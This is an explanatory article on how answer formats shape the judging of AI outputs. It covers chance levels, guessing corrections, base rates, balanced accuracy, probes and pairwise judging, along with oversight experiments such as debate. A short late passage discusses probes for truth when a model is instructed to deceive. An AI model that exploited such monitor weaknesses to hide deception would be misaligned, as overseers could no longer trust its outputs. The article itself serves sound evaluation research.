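# How binary and multiple-choice answer formats simplify the problem of judging AI outputs

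## What a judge has to decide under each answer format

A judge is the person or model that decides whether an AI system's output is right. Researchers score the judge's verdicts against the correct ones, called the ground truth. Most of what people want from a language model is open-ended output, such as a report, a program or an explanation, written without a list of answers to choose from. Experiments on judging very often use simpler questions with a few fixed options, of which one is right and the others, called distractors, are wrong. A judge who must pick one of the options faces a forced choice.

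Research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work their supervisors do not fully understand, often uses multiple-choice questions. According to *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of safety benchmarks, two datasets are common in the field: GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages. Both are multiple-choice. The answer options make scoring convenient, but they also change what the judge has to find out, and putting a single question in five formats shows how much.

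### One question, five formats

The question is which planet has the shortest day. The answer is Jupiter, at about 9.9 hours, according to NASA's *Jupiter*. NASA puts Saturn second, at 10.7 hours.

To be sure of the answer to the yes-or-no question "Is Jupiter the planet with the shortest day?", a judge must know that none of the other seven planets rotates faster, and the question doesn't indicate which of them might. A judge who knows nothing can still answer yes every time, and will be right half the time if yes is the correct answer to half of the experimenter's questions. This guessing score is called the chance level.

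If the choices are Jupiter and Saturn, the judge has to make only one comparison. It doesn't need to know anything about Neptune, because one of the two named planets must be the answer. The comparison is close, though, since their days differ in length by less than an hour.

The choice of wrong options can matter more than their number. For example, a judge might have to decide whether Jupiter, Earth, Mars or Venus has the shortest day. Guessing succeeds only one time in four, but the question is much easier for a judge who remembers that giant planets spin fast. That fact eliminates three options, so the judge doesn't need to know the length of any planet's day. Replacing Venus with Saturn makes the question hard again, because Saturn is also a giant planet.

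A model asked "Which planet has the shortest day?" might write "Jupiter", "the largest one, at just under ten hours", "Saturn", or "probably one of the gas giants", which is true but does not answer the question. If the judge has a reference answer, meaning a known correct answer, it must decide whether the model's answer says the same thing. Without one, the judge needs to know the astronomy, and it has no guarantee that the model's answer is right.

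A judge grading one-page explanations of why Jupiter's day is shorter than Earth's has to decide whether to pass the popular short version. Science Focus' *Why Jupiter spins faster than any planet in the Solar System* explains that the planets condensed out of a disc of material and conserved angular momentum, that a contracting body spins faster, as a skater does when she draws in her arms, and that Jupiter is the fastest because it is the most massive. The skater comparison is sound physics, but a full account also has to explain what slowed Jupiter down. According to Batygin (2018), *On the Terminal Rotation Rates of Giant Planets*, a planet that grows by taking in gas should end up close to breakup speed, at which its surface layers move about as fast as something in orbit. Jupiter turns at 28% of that speed. Batygin proposes that a magnetic brake between the young planet and the gas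 disc around it slowed its spin, though he treats his model's inputs as order-of-magnitude estimates.

Tides raised by the Moon have been slowing Earth's rotation for billions of years. In *A shorter Archean day-length biases interpretations of the early Earth's climate*, Spalding and Fischer (2019) think a day probably lasted between 9 and 18 hours for most of the Archean, roughly 3.8 to 2.5 billion years ago. At 9 hours, Earth would have spun faster than Jupiter does today, which is hard to explain by mass alone. So the judge of the page has to check each statement, notice what is missing, and decide whether leaving out the Moon is an error or a reasonable omission from a single page. Two competent astronomers could disagree about that last decision even if both had their facts right.

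### The set of correct answers

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) express the difference between these formats in symbols in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. Let S be the set of all possible finite outputs, and let A(Q) be the subset of S that correctly answers a question Q. A judge evaluating a free response R must decide whether R belongs to A(Q).

For the planet question, A(Q) contains "Jupiter", "It's Jupiter", "the fifth planet from the Sun", and their Finnish translations. Nobody can list the whole set, so a program cannot simply look R up in it. This does no harm in a few areas, such as mathematics, where a result has infinitely many equivalent expressions but a program can usually use the rules of algebra to check whether two of them are equal. Ordinary prose has no such rules for checking whether two answers are equivalent.

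Multiple choice avoids the problem by giving the model Q together with one correct answer a, taken from A(Q), and distractors w₁ to wₙ, all from outside A(Q). Only a counts as correct, however large A(Q) is, so a program can grade the response by comparing the letter the model chose with the letter for a.

The list of options rules out other right answers that differ in substance, as well as paraphrases. "Name a planet with a shorter day than Earth's" has several right answers, including Jupiter and Saturn, but only one if the options are Jupiter, Mars, Venus and Mercury. Often the list also supplies what is missing from a question, such as "Which of the following is true?" Chandak and colleagues used a language model to filter the 12,000 questions of MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten options, for those that make sense without the options, and about 5,500 passed. Of the 198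 questions in the most carefully checked part of GPQA, human annotators found 126 that were specific enough to stand alone and had a unique answer.

All of this assumes that a definite set A(Q) exists, and Chandak and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. It is harmless for the planet question but doubtful for the page about Jupiter and Earth, because whether the skater page belongs to the set depends on how much a reader can reasonably expect of a page.

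### Picking, verifying, matching and producing

The formats call on four different abilities, which Chandak and colleagues define by imagining a perfect solver for each.

| Task | What the solver receives | What it returns | Planet example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking | Q, one correct answer, n distractors | the correct answer | from "Jupiter" and "Saturn": "Jupiter" |
| Verifying | Q, one response | 1 if the response is in A(Q), otherwise 0 | for "Saturn": 0 |
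| Matching | Q, one response, a reference answer | 1 if the two mean the same in the context of Q, otherwise 0 | for "the largest planet" and the reference "Jupiter": 1 |
| Producing | Q | some member of A(Q) | "Jupiter" |

Verifying an answer is strictly harder than picking one from a list, in the sense that a perfect verifier can also pick but a perfect picker cannot verify. The verifier can check the options one at a time and return the one it accepts. The picker is only reliable when one of the options is correct. If it is asked for the largest planet and given only Saturn and Mars, it will return one of them, most likely Saturn, because it has no way to report that both are wrong.

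Producing has no fixed place in this order. Where there is only one correct answer, a perfect producer can verify: it writes its own answer and compares. The reverse route is hopeless in general, since a verifier would have to try string after string until it accepted one. As the number of correct answers grows, producing gets easier. A random guesser with a verifier beside it needs on average as many tries as the ratio of all strings to correct ones, and that ratio can be small. To write down two networks with different structures, it is enough to give them different numbers of links. To check whether two arbitrary networks differ in structure is a problem for which nobody has a fast general method. (Chandak and colleagues call it NP-hard, which is more than anyone has proved.)

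Matching an answer to a reference is usually a judge's easiest task, and the judge can do it without being able to solve the question. It goes wrong when the question has many substantively different correct answers and the reference is only one of them.

Chandak and colleagues gave actual models of various sizes the same questions from MMLU-Pro and MATH, a set of competition problems, in three ways. For picking, the model saw all the options. For verifying, it saw each option alone and got credit only if it accepted the right one and rejected every other. For producing, it saw no options. The models scored far higher at picking than at verifying or producing, and their scores on those two were close. The largest models, at 32 billion parameters, produced correct answers to only about 60% of the questions. Those models date from 2024 and 2025 and were small even then, so the gap between the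 tasks is more useful now than the 60% figure.

Newer findings are mostly consistent with this. *Chronologic* (2026) tests whether models can answer as people of a past period would have. Researchers took free-form answers that had scored badly and showed each one, next to the true answer, to the model that had written it. All the reasoning models could tell that their own answer was the wrong one. The researchers add that this seems at odds with earlier findings that models generate better than they understand, and that imitating the past may be unusual in this respect.

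The order can also reverse, because real models are not perfect solvers. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) tested five commercial models on the same questions about long recordings, with and without answer options. In 19% of cases a model was right only with options, and in 6% it was right only without them. On one question that asked for a summary, all five models wrote the right one without options, but four of them chose a more dramatic distractor when given options.

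### A restricted answer and a restricted verdict

Researchers call an experiment "binary" when it restricts either the model's answer or the judge's verdict. If the answer is restricted, the model must choose from a list, and the judge or solver can rely on one of the options being correct. If only the verdict is restricted, the model can write anything, and the judge can only say right or wrong. The judge then has no guarantee that a correct answer is present and may have to evaluate any answer in A(Q).

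Restricted answers and restricted verdicts can occur together or separately. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had model judges give a yes/no verdict on whether each of a weaker model's answers was correct. Some answers were choices from MMLU-Pro's options, so both the answer and the verdict were restricted. Others were solutions to school maths problems that the weaker model had worked out without a list of options, so only the verdict was restricted.

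*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three ways model judges usually work: they rate a single answer on a scale, say which of two answers is better, or rate an answer against a reference. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early and much-used source of such prompts, has versions of the last two. Comparing two answers that models have written freely differs from choosing between fixed options such as Jupiter and Saturn, because both answers may be wrong or both right. The verdict "A" then means only that A seemed better than B. Lin and colleagues avoided this format partly because it makes the judge solve something like a multiple-choice question, which makes the ability they wanted to measure harder to isolate.

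Four kinds of work show what the distinction does in practice.

In competitive programming, many different programs can solve the same problem. A machine marks each submission pass or fail by running it on test inputs, so automatic scoring does not require a restricted answer. However, if the tests leave out the inputs on which a program fails, the machine will accept an incorrect program, which is a false positive.

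A maths problem with a numeric answer is similar, except that the machine checks only the last line. One MMLU-Pro question asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The reference answer is zero, because the surroundings lose the entropy that the gas gains. Without options, Google's Gemma 3 answered 2.89 joules per kelvin, the figure for the gas alone, and no one needs to read the derivation to mark it wrong. The question's multiple-choice options do not include 2.89. Chandak and colleagues observed that models whose result is missing from the options typically try again or go through the options one by one, so the options can reveal a mistake that the model would otherwise have submitted.

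An attempted proof either establishes the theorem or does not, so the verdict is as clear-cut as in the two previous cases. Comparing it with a reference proof is of little use, because two valid proofs may share almost nothing and it can be very hard to tell whether they are equivalent. Unless the proof is in a formal language that a proof checker can read, somebody has to follow every step, which may take a specialist a week.

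An essay can also be graded pass or fail, but the experimenter has to choose the cutoff. *LongAudioSpan* graded free answers against a list of criteria and counted a score of at least 0.8 as a pass and at most 0.2 as a failure. It set aside the cases in between, about 39% of the total, which a judge of essays in ordinary use cannot do.

### Why researchers use fixed options, and who the judges are

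Frederick J. Kelly introduced the multiple-choice question in 1916 as a quicker, more objective alternative to grading essays, though he later warned that tests built on it reduce learning to finding shortcuts. Chandak and colleagues, who recount this history, say today's benchmarks use the format for the same reasons, because grading is fast, objective and easy to automate. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) also says the format became a de facto standard partly because its evaluation protocol is clear.

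Agreement about the ground truth probably matters more in research on judging. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) uses only multiple choice because the format allows a precise definition of correctness, whereas a free answer may be partly right, or the question may not settle what would count as right. The paper acknowledges that its results may not carry over to free text. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) warns that multiple-choice scores can reflect quirks of the option set and scoring rules as well as knowledge. The clearest demonstration comes from solvers that find correct answers after seeing only the options and never the question.

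The third motive is to save grading time and money, and it has weakened. Human graders in the study by Chandak and colleagues needed about a minute for each MMLU-Pro response and about five minutes for each GPQA question with its four responses, even with the reference answer in hand. When a language model did the matching instead, testing 17 models on free answers cost no more than testing them on multiple choice. The models wrote longer responses when they had options to consider, and the extra text cost more than the grader.

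In oversight experiments, the experimenter also uses the known answer, hidden from the judge, to see when the judge is wrong. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues gave people multiple-choice questions that they would answer badly on their own. Some were specialised exam questions from MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and others were QuALITY questions with a five-minute limit on reading. Participants could consult a language model, and the experimenters used the answer key to check whether this made them more accurate.

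Oversight research is ultimately about how well people can judge, but people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a weaker language model in their place, for instance to read a debate between two stronger ones. Another kind of judge is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes a text. A probe scores how likely a statement is to be true without reading any arguments. Its training data often consist of contrast pairs, in which the same question appears once with a true answer and once with a false one. Weak models can also label large numbers of examples for training a stronger model, which may then learn the weak model's mistakes.

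## Chance level and base rates

A fixed set of options also determines the score expected from guessing. A solver who picks at random among k options, exactly one of which is correct, succeeds 1/k of the time, so the chance level is 50% with two options, 25% with four and 10% with ten. When the questions in a test have different numbers of options, the test's chance level is the average of 1/k over the questions.

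A free answer has almost no chance level, because hardly any of the strings a model could write are correct. Guessing can still work when the question leaves few plausible answers. Someone who knows only the names of the eight planets will guess the one with the shortest day one time in eight, and a yes-or-no question gives a guesser 50% even without listed options. But guessing won't produce a valid proof or a long working program.

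*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) proposes merging the options of several questions into one pool, from which the model assigns an option to each question. Five questions with four options each make a pool of 20. This lowers the chance level for each question from 25% to 5%, and the probability of getting all five right by guessing from about one in a thousand to about one in 1.9 million. A model that recognises the right answers scores just as well, provided that no option written for one question also answers another.

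### Correcting for guessing

Suppose a solver knows the answers to a share s of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest. Its accuracy a is then s + (1 − s)/k, and solving for s gives

s = (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

A solver that scores 76% on two-option questions is (0.76 − 0.5)/0.5, or 52%, of the way from guessing to a perfect score. A solver that scores 64% on four-option questions is also 52% of the way, because (0.64 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.52, although its raw score is 12 points lower.

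Test designers write the same correction for guessing in different ways. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, gives one point for a right answer and subtracts 1/(k − 1) for a wrong one, so that random guessing averages zero. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of understanding audiovisual art, applies the rescaling formula to each question because the number of options varies. *FactoryBench* (2026) mixes formats and corrects scores because a raw score of 0.5 is no better than chance when the chance level is 1/2, but is above chance when the chance level is 1/4.

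The formula assumes that a solver either knows an answer or has no idea, but real solvers often have partial knowledge. For example, if the options are Jupiter, Saturn, Earth and Mars, the judge who knows only that giant planets spin fast must guess between the first two. On many questions like this one it would score 50%, which the formula turns into 33%, even though it doesn't know the answer to any of them. Asked the same questions without options, it might get far fewer than 33% right. The correction adjusts for random guessing but not for the help the options gave, so a corrected multiple-choice score doesn't estimate how often the solver would be right without options.

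A solver that ignores the question can score above the chance level of 1/k if the correct answer appears in one position more often than in the others. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) therefore reports two checks beside the chance level. One is a baseline that always picks the option that was most often correct in the training data. The other pairs each question with the options of a different question, and a model that relies on the question should then fall to chance.

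### Sampling error in small tests

Guessers rarely score exactly at chance. The standard deviation of a guesser's score on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the chance level. For 100 binary questions, this is 5 percentage points, so about 95% of guessers score between 40% and 60%. A judge that scores 58% on such a test may well be guessing, since roughly one guesser in fifteen scores at least that high.

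Comparing two ways of helping a judge is even harder. If each method is tested on a separate set of 100 binary questions and judges are right about 75% of the time with either one, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. A study of this size would usually miss a true 5-point improvement, and if it found a statistically significant difference, it would probably overstate the improvement.

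The obvious remedy is to ask more questions. The medical study used 3,842, which gives it a 95% margin of about 1.6 points either way. Another remedy is to test both methods on the same questions, so that neither gets a harder set. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) did this with 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. The standard deviation of a guesser's score is 1.6 points on the programming problems and 4.6 on the puzzles.

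Adding answer options also reduces the noise from guessing, so binary questions, though the easiest to explain, are the least informative per question. After the correction for guessing, a guesser's score on n questions with k options each has a standard deviation of 1/√(n(k − 1)). On 100 questions, that is 10 percentage points with two options and 5.8 with four. It takes 300 binary questions to measure a guesser's score as precisely as 100 four-option questions do.

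### Balanced tests and unbalanced outputs

When a judge gives a yes/no verdict on one answer at a time, a judge that approves every answer will be right as often as the answers are correct, so the chance level is not necessarily 50%. In one of the pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, the stronger model solved 74% of the programming problems on its own, so a judge that approved all of that model's solutions without reading them would be right about 74% of the time.

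Experimenters balance a test by making half of its items true and half false, so that a model can't score above 50% by always giving the same answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) balanced all ten of its datasets for a method that looks for truth in a model's activations. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that this balanced the training data too. A choice between two options doesn't need balancing if the experimenter shuffles their order.

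A method can also be tuned to a balanced test. Burns and colleagues compared their method with simply asking the model, and they improved this baseline by shifting the model's threshold until exactly half of its answers were "yes". This raised accuracy by about 5% on average. The adjustment is fair on a balanced test, but it would work very badly if only 5% of outputs were faulty. A judge that had to flag half of the outputs would then be wrong in at least nine out of ten flags.

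The meaning of a judge's test score depends on what proportion of the model's real outputs are faulty. A judge that catches 80% of faulty outputs and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones is 80% accurate on a balanced set, and 80% of its flags are correct. If only 50 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, it catches 40 of them but also flags 190 of the 950 sound ones, so only 40 of its 230 flags, about 17%, are correct. But its approvals become more reliable, since only 10 of the 770 outputs it passes are faulty. The drop in correct flags is therefore a much bigger problem for someone who must investigate every flag than for someone who only wants to filter out faulty outputs.

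In both cases, the judge flags 80% of the faulty outputs (its sensitivity) and leaves alone 80% of the sound ones (its specificity). Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, changes because it depends on the base rate. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives a real case from safety testing, in which 8.3% of the outputs were violations. The judge had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 85%, and 32% of its flags were right. On a balanced set, with the same sensitivity and specificity, about 84% of its flags would have been right.

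Base rates also distort the share of a model's answers that a judge marks as correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If only 20% of the answers are right, it marks 42% as correct. If 90% are right, it marks 84%. The judge therefore makes weak models look better than they are and strong ones look worse, and its two kinds of error cancel only when 75% of the answers are right. Subtracting the rate at which the judge accepts wrong answers, then dividing by the difference between its two acceptance rates, corrects the distortion. In the first case, (0.42 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3) gives the true 20%. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. The correction for guessing is a special case in which the test "accepts" every answer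 the solver knows and 1/k of those it does not.

The formula requires measuring the two acceptance rates on answers that humans have labelled. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labelled answers are enough to get an interval narrower than 10 points. It is harder to ensure that the rates also hold for new outputs. They stay the same when the share of faulty outputs changes, but there is no reason to expect this when the kind of fault changes. A judge that catches 80% of the errors an experimenter planted may catch far fewer of the errors a strong model makes.

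### Accuracy, macro-F1 and balanced accuracy

Researchers who cannot balance their data, or don't want to discard labelled examples to do so, use scores on which a judge cannot do well by always giving the same verdict. One is macro-F1. For each class of items, the F1 score is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts the items the judge rightly puts in the class, FP those it wrongly puts there, and FN those it misses. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect", however rare either class is. A judge that always gives the same verdict has an F1 of zero for the other one, so with two classes its macro-F1 cannot exceed 0.5. *ARFBench* (2026) gives the general cap as one over the number of classes.

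Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1 instead of accuracy. In their experiments, a strong model writes a solution and argues for it, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. The judge hears only that argument in consultancy, but also hears a critic in debate. The share of correct solutions differed between pairs of models, and consultancy made judges inclined to agree with the only speaker. With most solutions correct, accuracy would have rewarded that inclination. On the programming problems mentioned above, approving everything gives an accuracy of about 74% and a macro-F1 of about 0.42.

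Collot and colleagues object that macro-F1 still depends on the base rate. They recommend balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. The two scores react to the base rate quite differently, as the 80% judge shows when it stands beside a judge that approves everything:

| Judge | Share of outputs that are faulty | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 20% | 50% | 80% | 0.80 | 80% |
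| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 20% | 5% | 80% | 0.58 | 80% |
| Approves everything | 50% | 50% | 0.33 | 50% |
| Approves everything | 5% | 95% | 0.49 | 50% |

At a 5% fault rate, a judge that reads nothing gets higher accuracy than the working judge. Macro-F1 ranks the two correctly, but the working judge's score falls from 0.80 to 0.58 even though its behavior hasn't changed. Its balanced accuracy stays the same. Balanced accuracy also has a chance level of 50% at any base rate, which is why *AgentHorizon* (2026) uses it to score judges of AI agents that operate a computer.

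This objection to the debate study is less serious for comparisons of debate with consultancy within a pair of models. Both used the same questions and the same way of generating solutions, so their base rates were nearly the same and macro-F1 is a reasonable score. Comparing macro-F1 between pairs is riskier.

Balanced accuracy also involves a hidden choice, because it gives the two error rates equal weight. In the safety case with 8.3% violations, Collot and colleagues had a second judge with a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 92%. The first judge scores higher on balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%, but lower on accuracy and macro-F1. Among 1,000 outputs, it finds 16 more violations and raises 64 more false alarms. Collot and colleagues call it the better judge because they want to compare how often different models misbehave. They have a good argument for this purpose, since the measured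 difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. With the 80% judge, J is 0.6, and fault rates of 5% and 10% produce flag rates of 23% and 26%. A team with only two people to review the flags might still choose the second judge.

### Scoring by the better of two labellings

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the method of Burns and colleagues, learns without labels to sort answers into two groups, but its training does not determine which group contains the true answers. They measured its test accuracy under both possible labellings and kept the higher figure, which gives a small advantage to a method that has learned nothing.

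On 400 binary items, a guesser's score has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points and lands on average about 2 points from 50%, below as often as above. Keeping the better labelling turns every 48% into a 52%, so the average becomes about 52%. For n independent guesses, the expected score is roughly 1/2 + 1/√(2πn). Most of the test sets Burns and colleagues used had 400 items, and the smallest had 200, which gives 52.8%. The expected score is 54% with 100 items and about 59% with 20, and on a test with one item every guesser scores 100%. Averaging over many datasets does not remove this bias, because it is always upward. The bias fades once a method has real skill. A probe that is right 60% of the time will almost never score below 50% on 400 items, so its labels will almost never be flipped.

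The 52% applies only to independent guesses, and a probe's predictions are not independent. If a model's activations differ strongly along some direction, a probe that happens to lie near that direction will classify hundreds of items nearly all correctly or nearly all incorrectly, and the better labelling then looks impressive. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* describes choosing the labelling as taking one bit of information from the test labels, and argues for comparing CCS with untrained probes, some of which score far above 50%.

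Researchers can determine which of an unsupervised probe's two groups contains the true statements without using the test labels. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses a separate labelled validation set to choose the sign of each probe. Burns and colleagues sketch a method that needs no labels. If two statements fall into different groups, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement. The group that the combined statement falls into is therefore the false one. This works only if the model's activations also represent the truth of the combined statement.

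### Scores reliably below chance

Once the sign is fixed in advance, a score can fall below chance. A guesser would score 20% or lower on 100 binary questions only about once in two billion attempts, so a judge that scores 20% almost certainly has the information to separate right from wrong but uses it in reverse. Reversing its verdicts would give 80%. Cacioli (2026) argues in *Below-Chance Blindness* that scoring below chance takes more knowledge than scoring at chance.

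Psychologists have long compared test scores with chance to detect people who fake a disability. *Towards Solving the Riddle of Forgetting in Functional Amnesia* describes a patient who took a memory test with 50 two-choice items three times. Scores of 18 or more are compatible with guessing, and a lower score usually means that the person recognised some of the right answers and avoided them. She scored 26, 15 and 23. A guesser scores 15 or less about once in 300 tries, so the second result is suspicious, while the other two are consistent with guessing. However, a score at chance does not prove ignorance. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, note that a substantial proportion of fakers escape the test by deliberately answering at random.

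Deliberate avoidance of the right answer is only one possible cause of a below-chance score. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, on hearing tests, also lists systematic technical or procedural errors, and in a language-model experiment the first thing to check for is swapped labels. A below-chance score is also less informative when there are more than two options. A solver that scores 2% on four-option questions is clearly drawn to wrong answers, perhaps because the question writer chose popular misconceptions as distractors, but ruling out its choice still leaves three options. Free answers offer no such evidence, because a guesser already scores about zero and a solver can't score noticeably lower.

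A below-chance score may also reflect information about something other than the truth. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested language models on negated statements about geography, such as "Paris is not in France". Probes on the activations separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly in every model. Yet the answers of one model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, tended to rank false statements above true ones, with a d′ of −0.88. (d′ is the average score of true items minus that of false items, measured in standard deviations, and is zero for a guesser.) If the scores are roughly normal, a random true statement outranked a random false one only about 27% of the time.

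A second probe gives a likely reason. It was trained on simple statements without "not", and it also got the negated ones backwards. It had apparently learned whether a city and a country belong together and ignored the negation. Whether the model's answers followed the same cue from item to item is untested. If they did, reversing them would correct the answers to negated statements but make the answers to ordinary ones wrong, so the 73% that a better-of-two score would report here is not evidence of a usable truth detector.

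*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) warns against concluding from a below-chance probe that the model no longer represents the truth. When a model answers honestly, the true answer and the answer its instructions call for are the same, so a probe trained on honest answers may have learned to detect either. When the model is told to deceive, the two differ, and a probe that learned to detect the instructed answer scores below chance even if the activations still encode the true one. The paper recommends training on honest and deceptive examples together when labelled deceptive examples are available.

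## Judging by comparing the options with each other

Judging a right answer next to a wrong one is easier than judging a single answer, because the judge only has to decide which looks better, not whether either is good enough to count as right. It can choose correctly even if it doubts both. Signal detection theory, which radar researchers and psychologists use to describe how well an observer tells a signal from noise, quantifies this advantage. A drawback is that the options can give the answer away to a solver that has never seen the question.

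### How much a comparison helps

Suppose a judge's impression of how right an answer looks can be expressed as a number. The numbers vary, since some wrong answers look good and some right ones look odd. In the simplest version of the theory, the impressions of wrong answers follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of right answers follow the same curve shifted up by d′.

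To give a yes/no verdict, the judge needs a cutoff. If half of the answers are right, the best cutoff is d′/2, midway between the two means. A right answer falls above it with probability Φ(d′/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. A wrong answer falls below it with the same probability, so the judge's accuracy is Φ(d′/2).

A judge choosing between two options needs no cutoff. It picks the answer with the higher number, so it is right when the right answer's number minus the wrong answer's number is positive. This difference has mean d′ and variance 1 + 1 = 2, so the judge is right with probability Φ(d′/√2). With four options, the right answer's number must be higher than those of all three wrong answers, and numerical integration gives the probability of this.

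| d′ | Yes/no verdict | Choice between two | Choice among four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 64% | 39% |
| 1 | 69% | 76% | 55% |
| 2 | 84% | 92% | 82% |

At d′ = 2, choosing between two answers instead of judging one alone cuts the error rate from 16% to 8%, although the judge knows no more about either answer.

The last column also shows a limit of the correction for guessing, which treats 76% with two options as equivalent to 64% with four. A judge with d′ = 1 scores 76% with two options but only 55% with four, because each extra distractor is another chance for a wrong answer to look good. The correction therefore gives the same judge 52% with two options and 40% with four.

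The yes/no figures assume that the judge uses the best cutoff, and real judges often don't. Lin and colleagues found that all eleven model judges they tested marked too many answers correct, by 11 to 22 percentage points on MMLU-Pro. Suppose that half of the answers are right and a judge with d′ = 1 approves 72% of all answers. Its accuracy is 66%, only slightly below the 69% it would reach with the best cutoff, but it accepts 56% of the wrong answers instead of 31%. An experiment that uses only forced choices won't reveal this fault, because forced choices don't involve a cutoff.

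The formula for two options also assumes that the judge's errors about the two answers are independent. But a judge may, for example, dislike everything written about an obscure topic, which lowers both numbers equally and leaves their difference unchanged. If ρ is the correlation between the two errors, the difference has variance 2(1 − ρ), and the accuracy becomes Φ(d′/√(2(1 − ρ))). With d′ = 1, the accuracy is 84% when ρ = 0.5, compared with 76% when the errors are independent.

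The correlation can also be negative. When the options are "yes" and "no" to the same question, anything that makes "yes" look more likely makes "no" look less likely by the same amount. Then ρ is −1, the accuracy is Φ(d′/2), and the choice is no easier than a yes/no verdict. So comparing helps only if the second option provides information that the first one doesn't.

A different problem arises if the judge's impressions of right answers vary more than those of wrong ones, perhaps because some right answers are unusual. The best cutoff then moves away from the midpoint, and a single d′ no longer describes how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones.

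### Two-option accuracy and the area under the curve

One result holds even if the scores don't follow bell curves. The judge gives each answer a score, and the experimenter moves a cutoff from the highest score to the lowest. At each cutoff, the experimenter records the share of all right answers that score above it and the share of all wrong answers that do. Plotting the first share against the second gives the ROC curve, and researchers call the area under it the AUROC.

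The AUROC equals the accuracy of a judge that picks the higher-scoring answer from a random pair of one right and one wrong answer. When the cutoff is set at a wrong answer's score, the height of the ROC curve is the share of right answers that score higher. The area under the curve is the average of these heights over all the wrong answers, so it is the probability that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, with a tie counting as half.

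So if the equal-variance assumptions hold and half of the answers are correct, a judge with an AUROC of 0.76 can get at most about 69% of its verdicts right, not 76%, when it sees one answer at a time.

The theorem also requires that both measurements use the same pairs. A typical AUROC pools the answers to many questions, while a forced choice compares answers to one question. If a judge scores the right and wrong answers to an easy question 0.9 and 0.8, and those to a hard question 0.3 and 0.2, it will choose correctly on both questions. But the right answer to the hard question scores below the wrong answer to the easy one, so the AUROC over the four answers is 0.75.

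### When both answers are wrong

When a model writes both answers freely, both may be wrong, but a judge who must choose will still pick one. For example, a judge asked which planet has the shortest day may be very confident in choosing Saturn over Mars, although the correct answer is Jupiter. Its confidence reflects how much better one answer seems than the other, not whether the better one is right.

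How often this happens depends on the model that writes the answers. Suppose it is right 30% of the time and writes two independent answers to each question. Both are wrong in 49% of cases, both are right in 9%, and the pair is mixed, with one right and one wrong answer, in 42%. A judge that picks the right answer from 76% of the mixed pairs ends up with a right answer in about 41% of all cases (0.09 + 0.42 × 0.76). That is better than the model's 30% with a single answer, but 59% of the answers the judge picks are still wrong. In an experiment that used only mixed pairs, the judge's accuracy would be 76%.

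Letting the judge declare a tie doesn't solve the problem, since two equally good answers may both be right or both be wrong. The judge would need to be able to reject both. Chandak and colleagues point out that adding the option "none of the above" essentially turns a multiple-choice question into a verification task, because the solver has to assess each option independently. The judge then needs a cutoff again and loses the advantage of the comparison. With d′ = 1 and the midway cutoff, it would reject both answers in only 48% of the pairs in which both are wrong.

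### Scoring answers separately or side by side

In theory, a judge can get the full benefit of comparing two answers without seeing them together. It can score each answer separately, which researchers call pointwise judging, and a program can pick the one with the higher score. This works only if the scores are fine-grained enough that the two answers don't tie.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the replies of different chatbots. The judge, GPT-5, could give each reply any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. Two thirds of the pairs of replies to the same prompt tied. Among sets of four replies, at least two shared the top score 99% of the time. Picking the reply with the highest score, with ties broken at random, achieved only 21% of the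 improvement that a perfect selector would have made over a random pick, a percentage Landesberg calls the recovery.

Landesberg then took 7,000 pairs of replies and asked the same judge directly which reply was better, a method called pairwise judging. The judge could call a tie but did so for only 3.9% of the pairs, compared with 59.8% when a program compared its separate scores. Recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 3,662 of the pairs, the separate scores had tied but the reference scores, which served as ground truth, differed. The judge now made a choice in 98% of these cases, and 78.5% of its choices agreed with the reference. The judge evidently had information about the replies that its separate scores did not reflect.

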